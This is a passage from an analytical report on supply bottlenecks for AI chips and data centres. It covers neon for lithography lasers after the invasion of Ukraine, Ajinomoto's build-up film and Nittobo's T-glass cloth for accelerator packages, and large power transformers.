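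The opposing view is that Japan mainly gave its customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Goodman, Kim and VerWey predicted in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* that Korean chipmakers would want to buy less from Japan throughout the semiconductor supply chain, including products that the controls did not cover. ITIF gave the same warning in 2020. Korean chipmakers did buy less Japanese hydrogen fluoride, and its producers lost business they had held for years. Purchases of Japanese photoresist fell much less, and South Korea still relied mostly on Japan for it when the controls ended.

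Japan's government and its chemical companies had different interests, though both views treat Japan as a single party. When a Japanese resist maker supplies Samsung from a plant in Belgium or South Korea, the company keeps its customer, but the Japanese government loses some of its ability to stop the delivery. In that case, the threat to restrict exports weakens the government's control even though Japanese companies still dominate the market, and their market share would not reflect the change.

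## Neon and the fighting in Ukraine, 2014 to 2023

The war in Ukraine put more strain on the supply of a chip input than Japan's export controls had. In early 2022, two Ukrainian companies that may have made half of the world's chip-grade neon shut down, and analysts warned that some fabs could run short within weeks.

### Why deep-ultraviolet lasers need neon

Fabs use neon in excimer lasers, the light sources of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. The laser's chamber holds mostly neon, with a little argon or krypton and a trace of fluorine. A high-voltage pulse energises the argon atoms, which then bind to fluorine. The resulting molecule can exist only while it holds this extra energy, and within billionths of a second it releases the energy as ultraviolet light and falls apart.

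This makes the gas well suited to a laser, which needs more molecules ready to emit light than to absorb it. An argon fluoride molecule breaks apart after emitting its light, so it can't absorb any. Light crossing the chamber triggers other molecules to emit at the same wavelength, and mirrors reflect it back and forth until it forms a strong pulse. Argon fluoride produces light at 193 nanometres, and krypton fluoride at 248 nanometres.

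Neon keeps the electrical discharge even and carries off surplus energy when argon and fluorine combine, but takes no part in the reaction. Both tasks need a dense gas that does not react with fluorine. Neon makes up 96 to 97.5 percent of the mixture, according to SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war*. Helium does not react either, but lasers perform considerably worse with it, according to JRC's *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's research centre. Fabs have to replace the gas regularly, even though the neon does not wear out, because fluorine slowly attacks the electrodes and chamber walls, and the resulting impurities weaken the light.

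A fab without neon could not finish advanced AI processors or high-bandwidth memory, even if it had EUV machines. Those machines need no neon for their light, which they produce by firing a different kind of laser at droplets of tin. But a leading AI processor has dozens of patterned layers, and fabs use EUV only for the finest, roughly one to two dozen of them. They expose most of the rest with deep-ultraviolet machines, which do need neon. Memory makers use EUV less, and Micron made HBM3E, a recent generation of that memory, without it. Chinese fabs cannot buy EUV machines and pattern even their best AI chips with deep-ultraviolet light.

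### From steelworks to laser gas

Air is 0.0018 percent neon, so a plant has to process more than 55,000 cubic metres of air to get one cubic metre of neon. No company would do this for neon alone, but steelworks already separate air on this scale because they blow pure oxygen through molten iron to burn off carbon. Their air-separation plants chill and compress air until most of it turns liquid, then separate the gases by boiling point. Neon boils at a much lower temperature than nitrogen or oxygen, so it collects with helium in a crude mixture that is about half neon. A second plant, sometimes in another country, purifies the mixture to at least 99.999 percent neon for use in lasers.

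Only air-separation plants that make more than about 1,000 tonnes of oxygen a day yield enough neon to sell. The Soviet Union equipped all the oxygen plants at its steelworks to capture rare gases, and Ukrainian companies later became expert at purifying them. These companies bought crude neon from both Russian and Ukrainian steelworks, so the world's neon supply depended on trade between Russia and Ukraine, which began fighting in 2014.

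### The price spike after 2014

Russia occupied Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine was then supplying about 70 percent of chipmakers' neon, according to *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, a US International Trade Commission briefing (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022). The two largest purifiers, Cryoin and Iceblick, were in Odesa, well away from the fighting, but problems at the Russian border delayed shipments.

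DeCarlo and Goodman report that neon prices rose by more than 600 percent. JRC cites one account of a sixfold rise in almost a single day, and a German government estimate that the 2015 price was about 20 times that of 2013. The increase is much smaller in Ukrainian customs data, where the average export value of rare gases was $52 per cubic metre in 2013, $51 in 2014 and $174 in 2015. These data also include krypton and xenon. Most neon is sold under confidential long-term contracts, so the highest figures probably reflect what buyers without a contract had to pay.

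Laser makers responded by reducing neon use. They changed the software that controls gas replacement, and they purified used gas and returned it to the laser. JRC reports savings of 25 to 70 percent. A fab that halves its neon use doubles the time its stock will last, so these changes also gave chipmakers more protection for the next crisis without extra storage.

Buyers also looked for other suppliers. Chinese companies added a lot of capacity, and the gas company Linde invested $250 million in a Texas neon plant designed to make 40 million litres a year, about 11 percent of estimated world output in 2017. However, DeCarlo and Goodman were unsure of the plant's status by 2022. Ukraine lost about 20 percent of the world market. ASML reduced its purchases from Ukraine and Russia to about a fifth of its needs, but American chipmakers still got nearly all their imported chip-grade neon from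 Ukraine. They had little financial reason to change, since the US market for excimer gas was worth only about $40 million a year and qualifying a new source took 3 to 18 months.

### How much neon Ukraine was making in 2022

Neon was already scarce when Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. China had closed steel mills to reduce air pollution for the Winter Olympics. The closures also cut the supply of crude neon, and Chinese neon prices had quadrupled since October 2021.

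Cryoin stopped production on the first day of the 2022 invasion to protect its staff. Ingas, the other main purifier, was in Mariupol, which Russian forces besieged and largely destroyed. A third, smaller producer in Kyiv told customers it could not fulfil its contracts.

The most widely repeated estimate of the loss comes from the Reuters article *Exclusive-Russia's attack on Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips* (Alper, 2022). Reuters calculated that Ingas and Cryoin made 45 to 54 percent of the world's chip-grade neon, using the companies' own output figures and an estimate by the market research firm Techcet that chipmakers used about 540 tonnes in 2021.

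The published figures give roughly this range. Neon weighs about 0.9 kilograms per cubic metre, so 540 tonnes a year is about 50,000 cubic metres a month. Ingas made 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres a month and sold about 75 percent of it to the chip industry. Cryoin made 10,000 to 15,000 cubic metres a month. If all of Cryoin's neon went into chips, the two companies supplied 43 to 60 percent of that total.

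The estimate is uncertain because its inputs fit poorly with other data. A German government study put world production of pure neon in 2017 at about 360 million litres, or 30,000 cubic metres a month. Ingas and Cryoin would have made almost all of that. Since chipmaking accounts for about three-quarters of neon demand, Techcet's figure implies that world production more than doubled in four years. Either production grew that fast or at least one of the figures is wrong.

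Other estimates measured different things. Some of the reports that JRC collected put Ukraine's share of world neon production at 40 to 70 percent, while another put its share of all crude rare gases at 10 percent. Both figures could be right, because Ukraine purified crude neon from Russia and the second figure also includes krypton and xenon. China already had the most plants in 2018, with 43 percent of the sites that captured crude neon and 52 percent of those that purified it. But a count of plants does not show how much each one made or whether fabs had approved its gas.

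Ukraine's share of the world market was also a poor guide to individual buyers' risk. South Korea got 60 percent of its imported neon from China in 2021, 23 percent from Ukraine and 5 percent from Russia, according to the trade website Abachy. The war therefore threatened about 28 percent of South Korea's neon imports, compared with nearly all American imports of chip-grade neon.

### The forecasts and the outcome

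Most forecasters made their warnings conditional. Angelo Zino of the investment research firm CFRA told Reuters that chip production could suffer if stocks ran out by April and companies had not arranged other supplies. Techcet's president, Lita Shon-Roy, thought the largest chipmakers might have stocks for two months or more but that many smaller ones did not. Other estimates of stocks ranged from one to twelve months. JRC thought the disruption might be severe for the one to three years that companies would need to build capacity elsewhere.

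Chipmakers were more confident. Taiwan's economy ministry said local companies had safety stocks and expected no problem in the near term. Samsung and SK Hynix called the fears unfounded and said they had learned from 2014, according to Asia Economy's *Despite the Russia-Ukraine Conflict, the Impact on Korean Semiconductors is 'Minimal'*.

The forecasters were right about prices. South Korea publishes separate trade figures for neon, which makes its import price the clearest record of the shortage:

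| Period | Average Korean import price per kilogram | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $58 | KED Global |
| January 2022 | $122 | Abachy |
| April 2022 | $1,300 | Asia Economy |
| June 2022 | $2,900 | Abachy |
| 2022 as a whole | $1,612 | KED Global |
| 2023 as a whole | $163 | Calculated from KED Global |
| One month in 2023 | $54 | *Semiconductor "cold wave"* |

The annual figures come from KED Global's *Samsung to use recycled neon gas in chip manufacturing* (2024). The article gives them per litre, but they match the other customs data only if they are prices per kilogram. The April price is from Asia Economy. The last row is the least certain and comes from a gas vendor's summary of Korean customs data, *Semiconductor “cold wave” and the impact of localization in South Korea*. If that figure is right, neon cost slightly less within about 18 months of the invasion than before the war.

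The forecasts of lost chip production did not come true. No chipmaker publicly reported cutting output for lack of neon. World shipments of silicon wafers rose almost 4 percent in 2022 to a record, according to SEMI. They fell about 14 percent in 2023, but by then neon was cheap again and customers were buying fewer chips. A small fab could have stopped some of its machines without announcing it, so the evidence is weaker for the companies that Shon-Roy considered most exposed.

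The days-of-cover formula helps explain why production continued. If a Korean fab held two months of neon and lost the 28 percent of its supply that came from Ukraine and Russia, its stock would last about seven months, until late September. That was long enough for new supplies to arrive. An American fab that held the same stock but got 90 percent of its neon from Ukraine would have run out in early May. American chipmakers must therefore have held more than two months of neon, drawn on domestic production or found new sources faster than the usual qualification times suggest. Intel expected supplies of specialty gases to stay tight well into 2023.

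Chinese producers filled much of the gap in South Korea. Korean buyers paid an average of $2,280 per kilogram for Chinese neon in the second quarter of 2022, 6.5 times the first-quarter price, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews. They accepted the price because neon was still a tiny part of the cost of a chip. They also made the shortage worse by stockpiling, the Korean trade publication TheElec reported, much as computer makers had bid up memory prices in 1993.

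South Korea also began making its own neon. The steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC started work in late 2019 and completed the country's first neon plant in January 2022, a month before the invasion. The plant could meet about 16 percent of domestic demand, according to Asia Economy's *POSCO Achieves Localization of Production Facilities and Technology for Semiconductor Rare Gas*. By October, SK Hynix was using domestic neon for 40 percent of its needs and aimed for 100 percent by 2024, as Han reported in *SK Hynix Achieves Domestic Production of Essential Semiconductor Material 'Neon Gas'*. If the companies had started the same two-year project when the invasion began, the plant would have opened after the shortage ended.

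Weak demand also helped bring neon prices down. TheElec attributed the fall partly to Chinese and Korean suppliers, but also noted that Samsung and SK Hynix were running their fabs below capacity in 2023. If the chip boom of 2021 had continued, neon would probably have stayed expensive for longer.

In mid-2022, Russia's trade ministry announced limits on exports of rare gases. The limits gave Russia little leverage because it provided only about 5 percent of South Korea's neon, and its steelworks had relied on Ukrainian companies to purify their crude gas. The invasion had closed those companies, and Russian producers were reportedly releasing crude neon into the air because they had nowhere to store it.

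### Recycling after the shortage

Chipmakers developed more thorough recycling only after prices fell. In April 2024, SK Hynix announced a system, also built with TEMC, that captures used gas from the lithography lasers, stores it in a tank, and separates and purifies the neon. It recovers 72.7 percent of the neon, and the company hoped to reach 77 percent. Samsung planned to meet 75 percent of its lithography needs with recycled neon from 2025. Semiconductor Digest reports that the laser maker Cymer has qualified a similar system from another Korean company, EFC.

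SK Hynix estimated that recycling neon would save $30 million a year at one new fab, based on the 2022 price. At the 2021 price, about one twenty-eighth as high, the saving would be about $1 million. The main benefit in normal times is therefore security of supply. A fab that recovers 72.7 percent of its neon can make a two-month stock last more than seven months without deliveries.

### Who supplies neon in 2025 and 2026

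Nobody publishes reliable world market shares for neon. The Israeli news site CTech said in 2026 that neon inventories were still low and production capacity was still recovering, but it gave no figures. Korean neon prices had fallen by 2023, so a continuous shortage since the invasion is unlikely, but this does not show how much neon chipmakers hold now.

China is probably the largest neon producer, given its many steelworks and purification plants. South Korea's reliance on China began before the invasion. Han (2022) reported in *Dependence on Chinese Semiconductor Raw Materials Increasing Every Year for 5 Years* that China's share of Korean imports of five chip materials, including neon, rose between 2018 and July 2022. The loss of Ukrainian neon then increased this reliance. But in 2023, South Korea's neon imports fell to their lowest level in eight years, and China's share of them dropped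 sharply.

Some of the remaining dependence has moved to an earlier stage of production. In June 2026, POSCO (2026) announced that it had completed a plant at Gwangyang that can purify 130,000 cubic metres of neon, krypton and xenon a year, about 52 percent of the Korean chip industry's combined demand for these gases. POSCO says that the plant refines crude gas from POSCO's own steelworks, but the Chinese company Zhongtai owns 24.9 percent of the venture (POSCO, 2024). Zhongtai also agreed to supply the purification equipment and up to $7 million of raw gases in 2025 (Tang, 2025). Import statistics for pure neon would not show this connection, just as figures for Ukrainian neon did not show its dependence on Russian steelworks.

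South Korea replaced Ukrainian neon with Chinese neon during the emergency, and has since replaced part of the Chinese supply with domestic production and recycling. Public data do not show whether the United States and Taiwan did the same.

In July 2026 China temporarily banned exports of helium, a similar gas, according to Xinhua's *China imposes temporary export ban on helium* (2026). The announcement did not mention neon. If China also stopped neon exports, a Korean fab with two months of stock, 72.7 percent recycling and 16 percent of its needs from domestic steelworks would have enough neon for almost 18 months. New capacity takes one to three years to build, according to the trade magazine gasworld, but suitable sites already exist. In the European Union, steelworks with 40 percent of crude steel capacity produce no rare gases, though JRC calculates that they use enough oxygen to support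 production. China could therefore make neon very expensive for a year or two, but other countries could use that time to start capturing their own.

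## Insulating film and glass cloth for chip packages, 2020 to 2026

Fabs use neon early in production, so a neon shortage would affect nearly every advanced chip. Insulating film and glass cloth are used in the package that holds the finished processor, and a large AI chip's package needs far more of them than a laptop processor's. One Japanese company makes almost all of the film, and another makes about 90 percent of the most important cloth. The cloth has been scarce since late 2024, although no accident, war or export ban has interrupted its supply.

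### Inside a substrate

A processor die has thousands of tiny contacts on its underside, much closer together than the contacts on a circuit board. The substrate connects the die to the board through layers of copper wiring that fan out to more widely spaced contacts below.

Nittobo, a Japanese textile and glass company, draws molten glass into fine fibres, makes them into yarn and weaves the yarn into cloth (Sean, 2026, *What Does Nittobo Do?*). A laminate maker soaks the cloth in resin and presses it between sheets of copper foil. The substrate maker uses this laminate as a stiff core, drills holes through it and forms copper wiring on both faces.

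It then builds more layers on each side of the core. A machine presses a sheet of Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), an epoxy film filled with fine silica particles, over the wiring, and an oven hardens it. A laser drills small holes in the film, and copper plating fills them and forms the next layer of wiring. The film insulates each copper layer from the one below, and its smooth surface allows very fine copper lines. The film contains no glass cloth, so either material can run short while the other is plentiful.

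Ajinomoto, better known for food seasonings, has sold the film since 1999 and holds more than 95 percent of the market, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). Ibiden and Shinko Electric in Japan, Unimicron and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan, AT&S in Austria and several others buy the film and compete to sell finished substrates to chip companies. Ajinomoto doesn't make substrates itself. The phrase "ABF shortage" can therefore mean a lack of film or of finished substrates, and the two shortages have different remedies.

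### Why large packages need low-expansion cloth

Most materials grow when they get hot. A length L grows by

ΔL = α · L · ΔT

where ΔT is the rise in temperature and α is the material's expansion coefficient. For silicon, α is about 3 parts per million per degree Celsius, and for copper it is about 17. T-glass, Nittobo's low-expansion glass, has a coefficient of 2.8, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026). Ordinary electronic glass has roughly twice that.

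A 75-millimetre length of silicon grows or shrinks by about 0.045 millimetres when its temperature changes by 200°C, compared with about 0.042 for T-glass and 0.255 for copper. The solder between die and substrate hardens while both are hot. If the substrate then shrinks more than the die as they cool, the whole package bends, which can crack joints or lift contacts off the circuit board. Copper and resin shrink a lot, but the stiff T-glass cloth in the core restrains them, so the substrate shrinks by an amount closer to the silicon's.

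Bending is a bigger problem in larger packages. If a package of length L bends into a shallow arc of radius R, its middle rises above its edges by about L²/(8R), so doubling the length quadruples the rise at the same curvature. A thicker core resists bending but needs more glass cloth.

### How much material each package needs

The investment fund Palliser Capital published package dimensions in *味の素の価値の最大化* (2026), a presentation arguing that Ajinomoto should charge more for its film. The last two columns below are calculated from those dimensions. Film use depends on both area and the number of layers, while cloth use depends mainly on area because only the core contains cloth.

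| Package | Size in millimetres | Layers | Film, compared with the PC processor | Cloth area, compared with the PC processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PC processor | 42.5 × 37.5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia Hopper | 55 × 55 | 12 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 80 × 75 | 14 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 155 × 75 | 18 | 13.1 | 7.3 |

Failed substrates add to these amounts. Palliser Capital puts the yield of large, many-layered substrates at about 80 percent, so a maker has to start 125 to sell 100. To reach that yield over 18 layers, the maker has to get each layer right almost 99 percent of the time. A fault in the last layer also wastes the cloth and film in all the others.

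However, some of the growth comes from putting more silicon in one package. Blackwell holds two large processor dies, compared with one in Hopper. Per die, Blackwell uses about 16 percent more film than Hopper and nearly the same area of cloth. Each accelerator needs more material because its package is larger, but total demand has grown mainly because Nvidia and its competitors are selling many more dies.

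### Short of substrates, 2020 to 2022

The earlier shortage was of finished substrates. Demand for PCs, game consoles and servers jumped during the pandemic, after years of weak PC sales had given substrate makers little reason to expand. A fire at a Unimicron plant in Taiwan in October 2020 also removed some existing capacity.

Ajinomoto's accounts suggest that film deliveries kept growing. Sales in the division that makes ABF rose from ¥36 billion in fiscal 2019 to ¥70 billion in fiscal 2022, according to Palliser Capital. A supplier holding back the whole industry would be unlikely to nearly double its sales, though higher prices and more expensive grades may explain part of the rise. When PC demand fell, the division's sales dropped to ¥61 billion in fiscal 2023.

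Chip companies helped pay for new capacity. AT&S, for example, financed a substrate plant in Malaysia partly with advance payments from customers. A customer that pays in advance shares the risk that demand will fall before the plant opens, and can expect priority when output is short.

### Short of cloth since 2024

In the present shortage, glass cloth became scarce first. Wang and Wang, in *T-Glass shortage chokes CoWoS substrate supply, Nittobo delays ramp-up*, date the T-glass shortage to the end of 2024 and report that it disrupted substrates for CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process behind most leading accelerators. According to 小島 (2026), in the Toyo Keizai magazine article *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡*, executives at Japan's large laminate makers had been telling investors since about 2024 that a lack of glass cloth was holding back their sales, and were still saying so in August 2026.

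The only percentage estimates of the gap come from the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide, as reported in Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance. The estimates are 10 to 20 percent for the second half of 2026, and more than 40 percent for high-end glass cloth. They are best treated as rough guesses, because a distributor benefits when buyers fear shortages.

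Prices rose at each step of the chain. Nittobo raised its glass cloth prices by 20 percent in August 2025. The laminate makers Resonac and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical followed with 30 percent increases in March and April 2026, and substrate makers were raising prices by 3 to 5 percent a quarter. By August, Nittobo had largely completed its planned T-glass increases and had no more scheduled, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*. However, broker research summarised in 中财网's *日东纺AI电子布量利双升 T布涨价在即* (2026) forecasts further increases as new capacity opens.

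Ajinomoto's film seems to be in better supply. Its chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said in June 2026 that the company could meet demand until 2030 and that substrate capacity was the more likely bottleneck, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. Ajinomoto plans to raise capacity by 50 percent by 2030, TrendForce (2025) reported, and to open a third plant in 2032. Palliser Capital, however, reports that delivery times have doubled, and expects film sales to grow by more than 30 percent a year for two years, or almost 70 percent in total.

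Nakamura's forecast could still be right. Part of the growth in sales will come from higher prices and more expensive grades, and Ajinomoto can produce more at its existing plants by adding shifts, according to Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026). Palliser also has a financial interest in portraying the film as scarce and underpriced.

### Why Nittobo cannot expand quickly

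Nittobo has raised its expansion target several times. In 2025 it announced a ¥15 billion project to triple T-glass cloth capacity (Wang and Strom, *Nittobo to triple T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027*). By August 2026 it expected to reach three times its fiscal 2025 capacity in fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029. Its president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said "even this expansion will not be enough". In November it added ¥20 billion to reach 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*).

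Whether Hayashi is right depends on how far demand now exceeds supply. If the smaller estimate is correct, tripling Nittobo's capacity in two years could meet demand growth of 55 to 64 percent a year. If 40 percent of demand is going unmet, it could meet growth of only 34 percent a year. These figures assume that Nittobo's output in late 2026 is close to its fiscal 2025 capacity, and they leave out other suppliers, but they show why tripling capacity may not end the shortage.

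Little of the new cloth will arrive soon. A new plant in Fukushima will start shipping in July 2027, and Sean considers the furnaces that make special glass yarn the slowest step. Low-expansion glass melts at a higher temperature than ordinary glass and is harder to draw into even fibres. Thin cloth needs very fine yarn, which breaks more easily on the loom, and hollow or broken filaments can ruin the finished substrate.

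Customers also have to approve the cloth. Nittobo is developing a version with an expansion coefficient of 2.0. Laminate makers were already testing samples in early 2026, but the new cloth will not go on sale until 2028 at the earliest.

Nittobo also has reason to be cautious because it has misjudged demand before. In December 2019 it committed about ¥5 billion to new special-glass furnaces, citing 5G networks and servers, according to 日東紡's *スペシャルガラスの国内生産設備増強に関するお知らせ* (2019). 5G demand fell short of its expectations, and AI demand later took up the capacity. In 2025 its president at the time, Hiroyuki Tada, told private investors that electronic materials are volatile and that a downturn is certain to come, according to the meeting record in 大和インベスター・リレーションズ's *個人投資家向け会社説明会 ミーティングメモ* (2025). A company that builds for the peak of a boom may be left with idle furnaces, as substrate makers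 were left with idle lines in 2023.

Nittobo is paying for most of the expansion itself. Sean reports that the company plans to spend ¥45 billion of its own cash on capital investment in the year to March 2027, more than twice the previous year's amount. The Japanese government will contribute up to ¥2.4 billion to a ¥7.2 billion project for low-expansion cloth in Fukushima, according to METI's *供給確保計画の概要* (2025). Nittobo plans to keep producing there for at least ten years.

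The new plant is in the prefecture where the 2011 earthquake stopped production of both silicon wafers and BT resin. Nittobo also has two factories in Taiwan, where it plans to double capacity by March 2028, but Taiwan has frequent earthquakes too. Expansion will relieve the shortage but do little to reduce the damage that one disaster could cause.

### Other suppliers and substitutes

Several companies are trying to take some of Nittobo's business. Taiwan's Nan Ya Plastics announced a partnership with Nittobo in November 2025 and says that by 2027 it could make about 20 percent as much specialty fibre as Nittobo does now, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass cloth could be the next great AI shortage*. That would help buyers, but the market could remain about as concentrated. If Nittobo now makes 90 of every 100 units and triples its output to 270, while Nan Ya adds 18 and everyone else stays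 at 10, Nittobo's share would still be about 91 percent. Nan Ya may also not be a fully independent source, because it is Nittobo's partner.

Taiwan Glass has passed certification for its T-glass with domestic and foreign customers, according to a broker's report in 三立新聞網's *T-glass擴產追不上需求！「這大廠」明年EPS拚4.4元 法人喊目標價81元* (2026). This is progress, because in February 2025 Tada said that many companies were trying to copy Nittobo's low-expansion glass but no customer had fully adopted a rival product. However, Taiwan Glass was short of capacity. Unitika, a smaller Japanese company, makes very thin low-expansion cloth for phone chips. Its half-year operating profit rose 39.7 percent to a record ¥7.9 billion, partly because of film and glass cloth for AI servers and chips, according to 日本時事新聞's *ユニチカ、通期純利益予想を110億円に上げ 中間期は過去最高益、AI向け素材伸びる* (2026).

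Some proposed substitutes address the shortage of low-dielectric glass, which is used in circuit boards that carry fast signals, rather than the T-glass shortage. The Japanese glassmaker AGC sells a resin that lets makers of these boards use cloth one grade lower, and is developing a laminate without cloth, according to AGC's *Semiconductor-related Business Briefing* (2026). These products could help with T-glass only if Nittobo moved furnaces or looms from low-dielectric glass to T-glass.

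A glass-core substrate would replace T-glass directly, because its core is a solid sheet of glass instead of cloth and resin. The glass sheet stays flatter but is brittle and hard to drill. AGC is developing a glass-core substrate and its own build-up film. According to Digital Today, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects that even if chip packages start using glass by 2028, they will use it alongside ABF. Glass cores would threaten Nittobo's position much sooner than Ajinomoto's, since the wiring layers on a glass core still need insulation.

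### From materials to equipment

By mid-2026, finished substrates were scarce again. Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, expected the pressure on supply to last through 2028. In September, Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, argued that the main constraint was moving from materials to production equipment.

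The size of the packages makes this plausible. A Rubin Ultra substrate has about 13 times the layer area of a PC processor's substrate, so it needs far more time on the machines that press film, drill holes and plate copper. Low yields add to that time. Even with unlimited cloth, a substrate maker would need many more machines to deliver the same number of packages.

Ibiden's investments also fit Wu's argument, since the company probably would not spend so much if it expected cloth to limit its output into the 2030s. In October 2026 it announced another ¥151 billion for AI server and processor substrates, with capacity for Intel from 2029, according to Chiang's *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029* (2026). Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026) reports that a month later Ibiden allocated ¥171.5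 billion to GPU substrates at its Ono plant, which will start operating in the fiscal year that begins in April 2030.

But the cloth shortage continued. Nittobo's lines were still full in November, and its new Fukushima plant was eight months from its first shipment. Equipment is more likely to replace cloth as the main constraint after 2027, when more cloth arrives, than to have done so already.

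### Who gets the scarce cloth

Nittobo sells to laminate makers, who are several steps away from the companies that design chips. The shortage has brought those companies into direct contact with Nittobo. Chiang and Hsiao report in *Race for T-Glass heats up as AI giants lock in supply* that senior executives from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft were visiting Nittobo frequently by mid-2025. A Nittobo executive told Toyo Keizai that the company previously had no opportunity to talk to such customers directly.

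Large AI buyers Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026, a circuit-board executive told Nikkei, according to TrendForce. Apple sent staff to Japan and met government officials to ask for a larger share of Nittobo's output, Tom's Hardware reports. AMD and Nvidia also sent staff, but none of the three companies' trips produced additional supply, according to 9to5Mac. Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, asked Unitika whether it could make more cloth.

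Makers of phones and other consumer products are therefore the most likely to have to wait. An accelerator earns far more than a phone chip, so AI companies can outbid almost anyone. But Nittobo has not allocated its cloth by price alone. A seller that keeps prices below what buyers would pay has to ration in some other way, such as by favoring early orders, long-standing customers or large ones. Under such a system, small AI chip companies may have as much trouble as phone makers. Small buyers had similar trouble in 1993 and 2011.

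### The companies' power and its limits

Film and cloth seem to offer more control over AI than neon or photoresist do, because they are harder to replace than most gases and because accelerators account for a growing share of their use. Palliser Capital estimates that AI servers and other high-end computing will rise from 20 percent of film sales in fiscal 2024 to 55 percent in fiscal 2027. The rest would still go into PCs, ordinary servers and other products, so a general cut-off would harm their makers too.

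A seller of film or cloth would also find it hard to target one AI developer. Its product passes through laminate makers, substrate makers and packaging plants before it reaches a chip designer, whose chips then go to many cloud companies. Finished substrates are much easier to target, because each has a wiring pattern made for a particular chip. A substrate maker such as Ibiden knows which processor a substrate is for, although it may not know who will train models on that processor. But several companies compete to make substrates, so no single maker could block supply for long.

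The film costs so little relative to a GPU that its maker seems to have enormous potential power. Palliser Capital puts the film at less than 0.1 percent of the price of a Blackwell GPU, which sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Raising the film's price by 30 percent would add at most $12 to the cost of a GPU. Yet Ajinomoto has been reluctant even to raise prices. Nakamura said that raising prices just because other materials cost more could damage customer relationships, and that very high prices would encourage companies to develop packages without ABF.

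He may not have kept prices down. DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reported in May 2026 that the company had told substrate makers it would raise prices by 30 percent from the third quarter, which is hard to reconcile with his remarks in June. Either way, the dispute is about money, and neither Ajinomoto nor Nittobo has publicly tried to influence which AI systems its customers' chips are used to train.

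Both companies would also lose heavily from a cut-off. Electronic materials brought in 6 percent of Ajinomoto's sales in the year to March 2026 but 30 percent of its operating profit. Nittobo depends on them much more. Sean calculates that they produced about 85 percent of the profit from its business segments in the following six months. A company in that position can refuse a few customers during a shortage, when others will buy the cloth, but it can't refuse most of them for a political purpose without a government order or compensation.

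The Japanese government could give such an order through export licences, as its 2019 controls on photoresist showed. Doing so would risk retaliation from the countries that make and buy the chips, including the United States and Taiwan. Tada said in 2025 that Nittobo no longer did much business with China, so the government would also have much less influence over Chinese AI companies than Nittobo's market share suggests. Tom's Hardware reports that Japanese cloth makers have long restricted sales to companies that deal with Huawei and ZTE, and that this encouraged Chinese competitors to emerge.

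Those competitors could not match T-glass in early 2026, but an American buyer, Apple, had reportedly asked Mitsubishi Gas Chemical to oversee a Chinese company's development of a substitute. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical uses Nittobo's cloth in its own laminates.

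## Large power transformers, 2021 to 2026

Large power transformers help determine where a company can plug in accelerators, whose supply depends partly on film and glass cloth. Companies in many countries make them, so a buyer who can't get a transformer from Germany can try South Korea, Turkey or Taiwan. Since at least 2024, American buyers have still had to wait two years or more, because demand grew faster than the factories could expand.

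### How a transformer works

Power lines lose some of the electricity they carry as heat. A line with resistance R that carries power P at voltage V loses about

P²R / V²

so raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss to a hundredth. A generator step-up transformer raises the voltage where a power plant joins the transmission grid, and a substation transformer lowers it again near the customer. A large data centre might take power at 230 kilovolts and lower it to 34.5 kilovolts to distribute it around the site. Smaller transformers beside the server halls then lower it further.

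Inside a transformer, two copper windings surround a steel core. Alternating current in one winding creates a magnetic field that keeps reversing, and the changing field produces a voltage in the other. The voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns:

V₁ / V₂ = N₁ / N₂

Going from 230 to 34.5 kilovolts therefore takes 20 turns on the high-voltage side for every 3 on the other.

The largest transformers are about the size of a two-storey house and weigh up to 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Engineers design each one for the voltages, load and possible short-circuit currents at its site, and for the roads and railways it must travel to get there. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, estimates that manufacturers make only about 1.3 large units per design. If a utility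 loses a transformer, its neighbours may not have a spare that fits.

### What limits production

The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, an alloy of iron and silicon that is rolled and heated so that its crystals line up and it magnetises easily in one direction. The transformer maker stacks thin, coated sheets of this steel, because stray currents would overheat a solid block. Workers then fit copper windings insulated with paper and dry the assembly, since moisture weakens the insulation. After filling the tank with oil, they test the transformer in a test bay at voltages far above normal, including simulated lightning strikes. The capacity of these test bays limits how fast a factory can ship large units.

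Skilled labour is also scarce. Manufacturers told the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, that a lack of workers was one of their largest obstacles, according to the council's draft report *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024). Some had expanded during the housing boom of 2004 to 2007 and suffered badly after the 2008 financial crisis, so they were wary of expanding again. Nittobo has the same worry about expanding its glass cloth production. One large manufacturer told the council that more standardised designs could greatly increase output at its existing plants.

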